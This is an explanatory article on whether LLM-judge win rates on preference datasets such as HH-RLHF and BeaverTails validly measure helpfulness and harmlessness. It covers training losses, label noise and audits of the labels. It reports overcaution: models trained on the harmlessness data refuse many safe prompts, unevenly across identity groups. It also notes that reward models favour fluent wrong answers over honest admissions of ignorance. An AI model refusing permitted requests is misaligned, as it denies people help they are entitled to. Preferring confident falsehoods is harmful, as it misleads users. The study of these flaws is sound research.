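# Validity of LLM-as-judge evaluation on helpfulness and harmlessness preference benchmarks

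## Preference pairs, judge models and win rates

In LLM-as-judge evaluation, one large language model grades text written by another. Researchers use it mainly to compare methods of training models on human preferences. Each trained model answers the same prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with a fixed alternative and picks the better one. A method's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. The prompts, and often the alternatives, come from datasets in which people marked one of two responses as more helpful or less harmful. Published rankings of training methods are based on these win rates, and neighbouring methods often differ by only a few percentage points, so the validity of the rankings depends heavily on whether win rates track helpfulness and harmlessness or something else.

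### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that the landlord is keeping the whole deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and asks what to do. One response explains in four sentences that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, that landlords can generally charge for damage but not for ordinary wear, and that the tenant should begin by asking in writing for an itemised list of deductions. The other response is three times as long and gives an exact legal deadline for returning the deposit, a template letter, and finally a link to a government complaint form.

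An annotator reads a long and a short response to the same prompt and picks the long one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. The long response is called the chosen response and the short one the rejected response.

Annotators usually get brief instructions before they choose between responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, the best-known dataset of this kind. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the "more helpful and honest" response at each turn. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the "more harmful" response. The chosen response in the harmlessness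 pairs is therefore the worse one, and a developer who wants a harmless model has to train away from it. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmful" and let workers interpret both words as they saw fit.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a refusal is safe but often useless. Bai and colleagues found that scoring models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting labels for the other.

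### The Bradley-Terry model

A single pair records one verdict by one person. To learn from many thousands of verdicts, researchers need a rule that links them to quality, and the usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores alone:

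$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

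Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat the probability as the chance that a randomly drawn person would pick $y_1$. A value of 73% means that 73 raters in 100 would pick the long letter to the tenant over the short one.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences violate the model's assumptions in at least two ways. First, people's choices can be circular. They may prefer response A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A for brevity, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that pattern. Second, annotators differ. If half want a template letter and half want four sentences, the model gives both responses the same score, although hardly any annotators are indifferent.

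### Training on the pairs

Preference training normally starts from an SFT model, which is a pretrained language model that has been further trained on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). The older method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs $r(x,y)$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with a high reward, with a penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

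Preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced its standard form, DPO, with a short piece of algebra. The RLHF objective is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the SFT model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

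$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the SFT model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

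The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The fraction inside the log-ratio $\rho$ measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began. At the start, the fraction equals 1 for both responses, so the bracket equals $\log\sigma(0)$ and the loss is 0.693 per pair. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to the SFT model.

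The gradient of the loss raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF because the dataset came without an SFT model.

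Later methods change the loss. Write $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula, before the multiplication by $\beta$.

IPO (identity preference optimisation), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance from a fixed target, so that training stops widening the gap once it is large enough:

$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

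The constant $\tau$ in IPO plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. IPO departs from DPO because a pair with only one verdict looks unanimous, even if 20 raters in 100 would have disagreed. The Bradley-Terry model can match a unanimous preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimum of DPO gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. In a toy case with two responses that start out equally likely and a unanimous preference for one of them, the optimum of IPO at $\tau = 1$ gives the winner a probability of 62%.

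KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after the two psychologists behind prospect theory, drops the pairing and needs only single responses with the label desirable or undesirable:

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] \;\text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] \;\text{ if undesirable}$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio of that one response, $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and the two $\lambda$ weights let a developer count good and bad examples differently. To use HH-RLHF, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. They acknowledge that this assumption is naive. The better of two poor responses, for instance, enters training as a desirable example.

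SimPO (simple preference optimisation), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removes the reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and demands a minimum margin $\gamma$ between the two:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. A plain sum would create an incentive to inflate the probability of long responses, and dividing by these lengths removes it.

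### Three uses of a preference dataset

A result "on HH-RLHF" can refer to any of three activities, and papers often don't distinguish between them. One is training, described above, which uses the pairs to produce a model.

Preference pairs can also test a reward model's accuracy. Researchers hold back some pairs, have the model score both responses, and count how often the chosen one gets the higher score. Bai and colleagues held back 5% of their data in their standard split and tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both model size and the amount of training data. The human labels serve as the answer key, and the test requires no new responses.

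The remaining use, and the one at issue here, is as a source of prompts and baseline responses for comparing trained models. The researcher takes the held-back prompts, has each model write a fresh response $y_i$ to each, and asks a judge to compare it with a baseline response $b_i$, commonly the dataset's chosen response. Over $N$ prompts,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge picks } y_i \text{ over } b_i\big]$$

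In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model outputs with the chosen responses in the single-turn part of the HH-RLHF test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tested that improved on the chosen responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on a mixture of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, then had a version of GPT-4 compare the outputs with a similar baseline on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

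In this use, there are no human labels to check the judge's verdicts against. The annotator who labelled the tenant's pair never saw the response that a DPO model writes two years later, so the human label only determines which response serves as the baseline. That baseline is not necessarily a good response, since all we know is that one worker preferred it to one other response. A win rate of 50% means parity with baselines chosen this way.

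A model's success at ranking existing responses does not always match its success at writing new ones. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with DPO gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability in only about half of their own training pairs, the rate expected by chance. Yet in the same paper, DPO raised the win rate of an SFT model built on Mistral-7B from 6.2% to 12.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline.

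Win rates against a common baseline can mislead when preferences are not transitive. In a table of preferences among four options that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues constructed for another purpose, option 1 beats option 2 in 99% of comparisons, and option 4 beats option 2 in 75%. Option 1 therefore looks far stronger than option 4 when option 2 is the baseline, yet option 4 beats option 1 in 75% of direct comparisons. This reversal could not happen under the Bradley-Terry model, so anyone who ranks methods by their win rates against one baseline is relying on something like that model, whether or not the training methods used it.

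### From human raters to judge models

Before judge models, people compared model responses. In a study by Bai and colleagues, workers chatted with two models at once and picked the better response at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, the scale used to rate chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate.

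Such comparisons are slow and costly because each new model writes new responses that somebody has to read. In one early experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four training methods at seven model sizes, for a total of 28 models. If each were judged on 500 prompts, an illustrative figure, that would take 14,000 comparisons, which would have to be repeated whenever someone changed a setting. The standard of human judgment also shifts over time. Bai and colleagues caution that their pool of workers changed during the project and probably improved.

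A judge model needs no recruiting and can make thousands of comparisons in parallel. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human raters for their main results and ran a smaller human study to justify this. That study covered summaries of forum posts, not HH-RLHF dialogues, and had enough raters to collect repeated judgements for only two of its three comparisons. By early 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues were describing judging by GPT-4 as "now standard practice". Researchers still used human votes as well. Meng and colleagues, for example, also reported a ranking from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous responses.

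### Reliability, agreement and validity

A judge is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. It agrees with humans if it picks the same responses as human raters. Researchers report this agreement as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The judge's verdicts have construct validity if they measure the intended quality, here helpfulness or harmlessness.

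The tenant's two responses show how the first two properties can hold without the third. Suppose the judge picks the long response all ten times, even when the two responses swap places in its prompt, and nine out of ten annotators pick it too. Reliability and agreement are both excellent, but the long response gives a deadline from another country's law and a broken link. A tenant who follows it would wait for a meaningless date and then look for a form that does not exist, while the short response would have gotten the tenant a list of deductions within the week.

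The example is invented, but Bai and colleagues report the same pattern in practice. They did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. The team's reward models had a related weakness. In one test item, a question about how American presidential elections work, the better response is an admission of ignorance and the worse one is a fluent explanation with wrong numbers of electors. The reward models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. Anthropic's researchers wrote that item by hand, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

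Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest responses, so a dead link ought to count against a response by the dataset's own standard. These instructions fit badly with the view that helpfulness is simply what people choose, which would make agreement with annotators sufficient, although that view is coherent and the decision not to define helpfulness for workers gives it some support. Asking a hundred more annotators to read the same two texts at the same speed would probably raise confidence in the wrong answer, because somebody has to click the link and look up the deadline to find the errors.

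## What the human labels record

### How Anthropic collected the labels

A small group of workers labelled HH-RLHF, and Anthropic selected them for their writing. Bai and colleagues started with workers in the United States who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check than choices. They also hired workers through the freelancing site Upwork. They never filtered anyone for agreement with other workers or with Anthropic.

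At each turn, a worker picked one response, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also rated how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset has no ties, and a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

In the helpfulness task, the conversation followed the better response and tended to improve. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, it followed the more harmful response and got worse. The researchers wanted workers to be able to trick the model thoroughly, but came to believe that this design made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to let conversations follow the better response. In the harmlessness data as other researchers use it, "chosen" marks the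 response that seemed less harmful to the worker, which is the one the worker did not pick.

The data came in three tranches, each from a stronger set of models:

- The base tranche has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The responses came from a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like an ordinary language model with some example dialogues in its prompt.
- The second tranche has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Here the system usually generated 16 responses at a time and used a reward model to select the best ones, a technique called rejection sampling.
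- The online tranche has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness data. It came from RLHF models that the team updated about once a week for five weeks.

About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons therefore involve the earliest and weakest model. Workers who tried to elicit harmful responses usually had to choose between two responses from a model with almost no safety training.

The researchers deliberately gave no definitions, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

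### What 63% agreement implies

Anthropic's researchers also labelled about 320 pairs from the test set. They picked the same response as the workers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so the figure corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26.

How often were the workers right? Assume that every pair has a better response, that a worker identifies it with probability $a$ and a researcher with probability $b$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

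$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.63, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad (2a-1)(2b-1) = 0.26$$

If the researcher and the worker are equally accurate, each with accuracy $a$, then $a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.63$, and each is right about 75.5% of the time. If the researcher is always right, the worker is right 63% of the time. If the researcher is right 90% of the time, the worker is right about 66% of the time. We can't determine which of these is true from the agreement rate alone.

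With only 320 pairs, sampling error puts the 63% in a range of roughly 58% to 68%. If the raters are equally accurate, that range implies each is right between 70% and 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was poor, because their reward models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

These numbers put a ceiling on measured accuracy. A perfect judge, one that always picks the better response, matches the label only when the worker was right, so it scores 75.5% in the first case and 63% in the second. A judge whose true accuracy is $q$ and whose errors are independent of the worker's has a measured accuracy of

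$$m = qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,q$$

If 75.5% of the labels are correct ($a$ = 75.5%), a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 70.4%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65.3%. Label noise has cut the gap between them from 10 points to 5.1, about half. If $a$ is 63%, the scores are 60.4% and 57.8%, and the 2.6-point gap could easily be mistaken for chance.

The ceiling assumes that errors are independent. A model that learns the workers' preference for dead web addresses, for example, can exceed the ceiling by repeating their mistakes. But some of the errors do seem to be scattered. The largest reward model, trained only on the workers' labels, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as we would expect if training averaged out individual errors.

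### What the chosen "harmless" responses contain

A harmlessness label can be correct and still mark a bad response as chosen, because it only compares two responses. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then hand-annotated a random 10% (4,200) of the roughly 42,000 chosen harmlessness conversations. They judged whether the assistant had declined to go along with the provocation, and did not dispute the workers' ideas of harm.

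Only 11.8% of the conversations were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the assistant did no harm only because it failed, producing strings of symbols, repeating the question, misunderstanding it or asking for more information. The remaining 43.7% were harmful because the assistant answered the provocation directly or expressed hostile opinions about minorities. These responses counted as chosen because the alternatives were worse.

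Sampling error on these shares is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The annotation is a bigger concern, because the paper's authors did it themselves and only one of them read each conversation, so there is no agreement rate for their categories. Some of the boundaries are debatable, since a request for more information can be a sensible reply to an unclear message. Some of the "provocations" were innocent. One worker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. An ordinary answer to either question is harmless but isn't a refusal, and if the annotators counted such answers as harmful, the 43.7% is too high. Even if a third of that category belonged elsewhere, 29% of the chosen responses would still be harmful.

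*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a far lower figure from an automated check, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the chosen response unsafe in 6.6% of 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs. That sample may include helpfulness pairs, where unsafe responses are rare, and the model may have been more lenient than the human annotators. GPT-4o-mini also rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. Only 8% of the pairs had the contrast most people would expect in a harmlessness pair, with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

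Chehbouni and colleagues also tested what models learn from this data. They chose three old models, GPT-2 large, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-2.7B, because none had been through extensive safety training. They used DPO to train three versions of each: one on the helpfulness data alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset after removing prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then measured refusals on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them.

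The models trained on helpfulness data refused almost nothing. When trained on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. The figures were 44% and 16% for Pythia, and 63% and 26% for OPT. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also counts apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% from the version trained on helpfulness data. Some of the apparent safety probably comes from imitating the failed responses that make up 44.5% of the audited sample.

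Refusal rates also varied by identity group. Chehbouni and colleagues rewrote each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination with 50 identity terms. On the safe versions, the fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% that used the word "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data. Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT. Refusals rose slightly for Pythia, so the wording of the prompts explains only part of the problem.

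The audit ends with a survey of 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, ranked by Google Scholar's relevance measure. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a general benchmark for preference training or cited it as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness and treated it as a necessary consequence of making models safer, although Bai and colleagues had described it partly as a limitation of their data. A harmlessness win rate in a paper on training methods is therefore often based on labels that nobody selected for measuring safety.

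### Relabelling by language models

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check the labels. They had it pick the better response in each pair four times, without using the human label. They recorded "same" if at least three verdicts matched the label, "opposite" if at least three contradicted it, and "vague" if the verdicts split evenly. They instructed GPT-4 to decline to choose if both responses were toxic or harmful. They then removed the vague and toxic pairs, along with pairs that had identical or empty responses, and published the rest as CHH-RLHF, a "clean" version of the dataset.

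Their counts for the test pairs work out to the following shares. The few identical and empty pairs make up the remainder.

| Test pairs | Number | GPT-4 agrees with the label | GPT-4 prefers the rejected response | Toxic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, base | 2,341 | 73% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 2,746 | 64% | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Helpfulness, online | 1,134 | 51% | 42% | 1% | 5% |
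| Harmlessness, base | 2,307 | 35% | 21% | 39% | 5% |

Agreement on helpfulness falls from 73% to 51% as the models that wrote the responses improve. Bai and colleagues' reward models similarly became less accurate when both responses had high scores. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Comparisons between current models probably resemble the online tranche more than the base tranche.

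GPT-4 classified 39% of the pairs in the harmlessness data as toxic, close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found by hand. This similarity makes it less likely that their figure was skewed by their grading the pairs for their own study.

CHH-RLHF is cleaner mainly in that GPT-4 judges it consistently. Liu and colleagues kept the "opposite" pairs as correctly labelled, which makes sense only if GPT-4's verdict replaced the human one. Accuracy on CHH-RLHF therefore largely measures agreement with GPT-4. The best reward model in their tests, Starling-34B, reached 80% on the mixed test set, but Starling comes from a project on training with AI feedback, so some of its lead may reflect preferences it shares with GPT-4. The prompt, as printed, also always lists the human-chosen response first, so if GPT-4 tended to pick the first response, that would inflate its agreement with the human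 labels.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that contradict each other. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Measure how much probability Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, gives to the human label, first with no example and then with each similar pair and its label as an example.
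3. Flag the 8,500 pairs for which the average change is most unusual compared with their neighbours.
4. Show Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair next to its most contradictory neighbour, and ask whether either label is objectively wrong.

Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases and identified 3,873 flawed training pairs. It attributed the error to the flagged pair 32% of the time, compared with 15% for randomly picked pairs. In the test set, the same procedure found 191 errors among 450 flagged pairs and their neighbours. In one of them, somebody who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The chosen response suggests trying it out before leaving, and the rejected one suggests a bus or an Uber. This label could come from a worker who forgot that the task was to pick the more harmful response, an honest difference of opinion, or a stray click.

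The earlier arithmetic implies that about 24.5% of labels are wrong if workers and researchers are equally accurate. Gemini's judgments of random pairs provide a rough check. It flagged 15% of random training labels and 18% of random test labels as wrong, but it was instructed to ignore toss-ups. The two estimates are compatible if the errors it did not flag are mostly close calls.

The study used no new human labels. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same test cases, and any two of the three models agreed 60% to 68% of the time. Chance would produce 53% to 57% agreement, given how often each model reported a contradiction. All three agreed on 48% of cases, against about 33% by chance. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how readily each model calls a label wrong.

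Their training experiment provides some evidence that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments alone. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the whole dataset, including the flawed labels. Late in training, it ranked the chosen response higher in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs Gemini had marked as flawed. The model had trained on those labels and still learned the opposite, because the rest of the data favored the opposite preference. This confirms that the labels contradict most of the dataset, but not that they are wrong, since a sincere minority view would produce the same result.

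When Song and colleagues flipped or deleted the flawed labels and retrained the model from scratch, its accuracy on the original test set rose only from 68.5% to 69.0%. Most of the gap between the model and the labels must therefore come from pairs that the audit never flagged. The 68.5% is above the 63% ceiling that would apply if Anthropic's researchers were always right, so either the workers were right more than 63% of the time, or the model has learned their habits. When simply asked which response was better, Qwen3.5-27B matched 65% of the test labels and Gemma3-12B matched 61%, close to the researchers' own 63%.

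### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

One response to these problems is to write down definitions and label the two qualities separately. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *BeaverTails* with more than 70 full-time annotators. The researchers took provocative questions largely from Anthropic's red-teaming data and generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

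Under this scheme, an annotator can record that a detailed recipe for methamphetamine is both very helpful and extremely harmful, which HH-RLHF does not allow. The safe label is also an absolute judgement, so a harmful response does not count as harmless just because the response it was compared with was worse.

The labels also reflect some odd definitions in the annotators' guide. Annotators were supposed to leave correctness out of the helpfulness ranking and to treat factual errors as unsafe only where they concern safety, law or morality. The false legal deadline in the tenant's long letter would not lower its helpfulness ranking. It could lead an annotator to label the letter unsafe, as misinformation about the law, but only if the annotator knew the right deadline.

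Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately didn't make people agree more on preferences. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators found it much easier to agree on whether an answer was safe (81.7% agreement) than on which answer was more helpful (62.4%) or more harmless (60.9%). The two ranking figures are close to the 63% for HH-RLHF, even though the BeaverTails annotators had detailed instructions and a rule that should have settled many harmlessness comparisons in advance.

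Ji and colleagues report that for the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the research team so much that a large part of the rankings was unusable. After the switch to two stages and 14 categories, agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15%. Those tests compared the annotators with the researchers who wrote the rules, so the rise shows that the rules became easier to apply, not that they are good rules. Under the guide, for example, annotators count strong opinions on political topics as unsafe and treat even accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups with caution. Another team could reasonably decide both points differently and train its annotators to agree just as well.

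Two teams' rules sometimes lead to different labels for the same response. PKU-SafeRLHF, a successor to BeaverTails, has 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for checking safety against written policies, reports that some PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped under a rubric based on one from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the flipped labels were on borderline responses that contained factual material in neutral language that somebody could still use to cause harm.

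A rise in agreement is even harder to interpret when a model takes part in the labelling. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that having a team of more than 28 annotators work with AI made the labels much more consistent. According to *CourtGuard*, the AI was GPT-4, and it was used because even trained annotators were inconsistent. Suppose two annotators agree 65% of the time when they work alone. If both now accept the same suggestion from a model on 60% of items and judge the rest as before, their agreement rises to 86%. Their accuracy improves only if the model's suggestions are better than their own judgements. Such labels are also a poor test of a judge from the same family of models, because they would partly reflect that family's own judgements.

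The preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are relative, like those in HH-RLHF, so the chosen response can be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that GPT-4o-mini rated the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs. In one pair, someone asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. The chosen response discusses where to put the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

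Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness may still be better for training. Ji and colleagues compared a model trained on separate rankings with one trained on a single ranking that combined both qualities. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first model beat the original Alpaca-7B in 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while the second beat it in 65% and 69%. The two models also used different training algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

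### Whether every label reflects a preference

The arithmetic above assumes that each pair has a better response, which annotators sometimes miss, but in some pairs neither response may be better. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave different answers to the same policy question from one interview to the next, as if at random. They had no opinion but answered because the interviewer asked for one. Survey researchers, following Converse, call these "non-attitudes". A worker who has to pick between two similar answers about oregano may be in the same position. If so, the choice is still recorded like any other label, and a judge that picks the other answer has not made a mistake.

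The agreement rates for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails compare different people, so they can't distinguish indifference from conflict. Two people agree half the time if neither has a preference, and also if they are drawn at random from a population evenly divided between two firm opinions. Showing a worker the same pair again some weeks later would test for the difference directly.

There is some evidence for several causes of disagreement:

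- **Unclear instructions.** Ji and colleagues traced much of their early trouble to one question that their guide had left open, namely how far a wrong answer counts as a harmful one. Clearer rules can fix this.
- **Conflicting values.** Their annotators and researchers also clashed over how an assistant should discuss marijuana legalisation and gun control. Rules can hide this kind of disagreement, but the people who use the model will still have it.
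- **Close calls.** Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the labels least often in the online tranche, where both responses came from the best models. Non-attitudes are most likely here.
- **Mistakes.** The drink-driving pair is hard to explain as anybody's considered view.

Nobody has established how much each of these contributes to the 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, which should have removed some of the non-attitudes, but people who choose at random may still report a strong preference.

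Anthropic's researchers could reply that they wanted diverse, untrained judgement, and that a guide written by a few researchers would have replaced the public's ideas with their own. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the vagueness went too far, because the dataset gives a prompt about alphabet soup the same weight as one about violent crime.

The reply works fairly well for training. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels at once, so individual slips tend to cancel, and the model can end up closer to a considered verdict than the average worker, though 20 prolific workers may be too few for this to happen. It doesn't work for the test set, where a single click determines which answer in each pair counts as correct. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, an average of 3.34 people labelled each answer, so researchers can at least set aside the answers on which they disagreed.

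## How a judge model scores methods on these datasets

Researchers make a series of small decisions between choosing a test prompt and reporting a win rate, and most of them can change the result. Two papers document the usual procedure on HH-RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used it when they introduced DPO. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, used nearly the same procedure to test a variant of DPO that adjusts the constant $\beta$ during training.

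| | DPO (2023) | LSC-DPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Pythia-2.8B | Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B |
| Test prompts | HH-RLHF conversations with one human message | The harmless-base and helpful-base subsets, scored separately |
| Sampling | Several temperatures | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
| Baseline response | The dataset's chosen response | The dataset's chosen response |
| Judge | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4, June 2023 version |
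| Order of responses | Random | Random |

### Prompts and sampled responses

The choice of prompts matters most for the harmlessness data, where a model continuing a longer conversation starts from a transcript in which the assistant has already misbehaved. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by using only single-message conversations. Qu and colleagues scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and their method won about 79% of comparisons on harmless-base and 82% to 87% on helpful-base, depending on the model. A pooled figure would have depended partly on how many prompts came from each subset.

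Each trained model then writes a response to every prompt. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0, it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Top-p sampling at 0.9 also excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 10% of the probability.

A small change in temperature can matter as much as a change of training method. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their summarisation models on news articles, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.25 lowered the win rate against the reference summaries from 36% to 31% for DPO and from 26% to 23% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On HH-RLHF, they tried several temperatures and compared methods at the best one for each. If researchers pick the best temperature using the test results, every method looks a little better than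 it is, and the methods with the most variable results gain the most. Qu and colleagues used the same temperature for all methods, which avoids this problem but may suit one method better than another.

Researchers also limit the length of responses. Rafailov and colleagues print two DPO responses that reached the limit and stop mid-sentence. One answers a user who wanted help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model wrote a long paragraph of history and then repeatedly offered to write the essay until it ran out of space. GPT-4 still preferred this to the chosen response, in which the assistant doubted that it could write an essay and asked what the user wanted to say.

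### The template and the verdict

A script inserts the prompt and both responses into a fixed template and sends the completed text to the judge. In the DPO paper, the template for dialogues begins: "For the following query to a chatbot, which response is more helpful?" The judge, GPT-4, had to write one sentence comparing the responses and then, on a new line, the letter A or B. The script reads the letter and looks up which response had that label.

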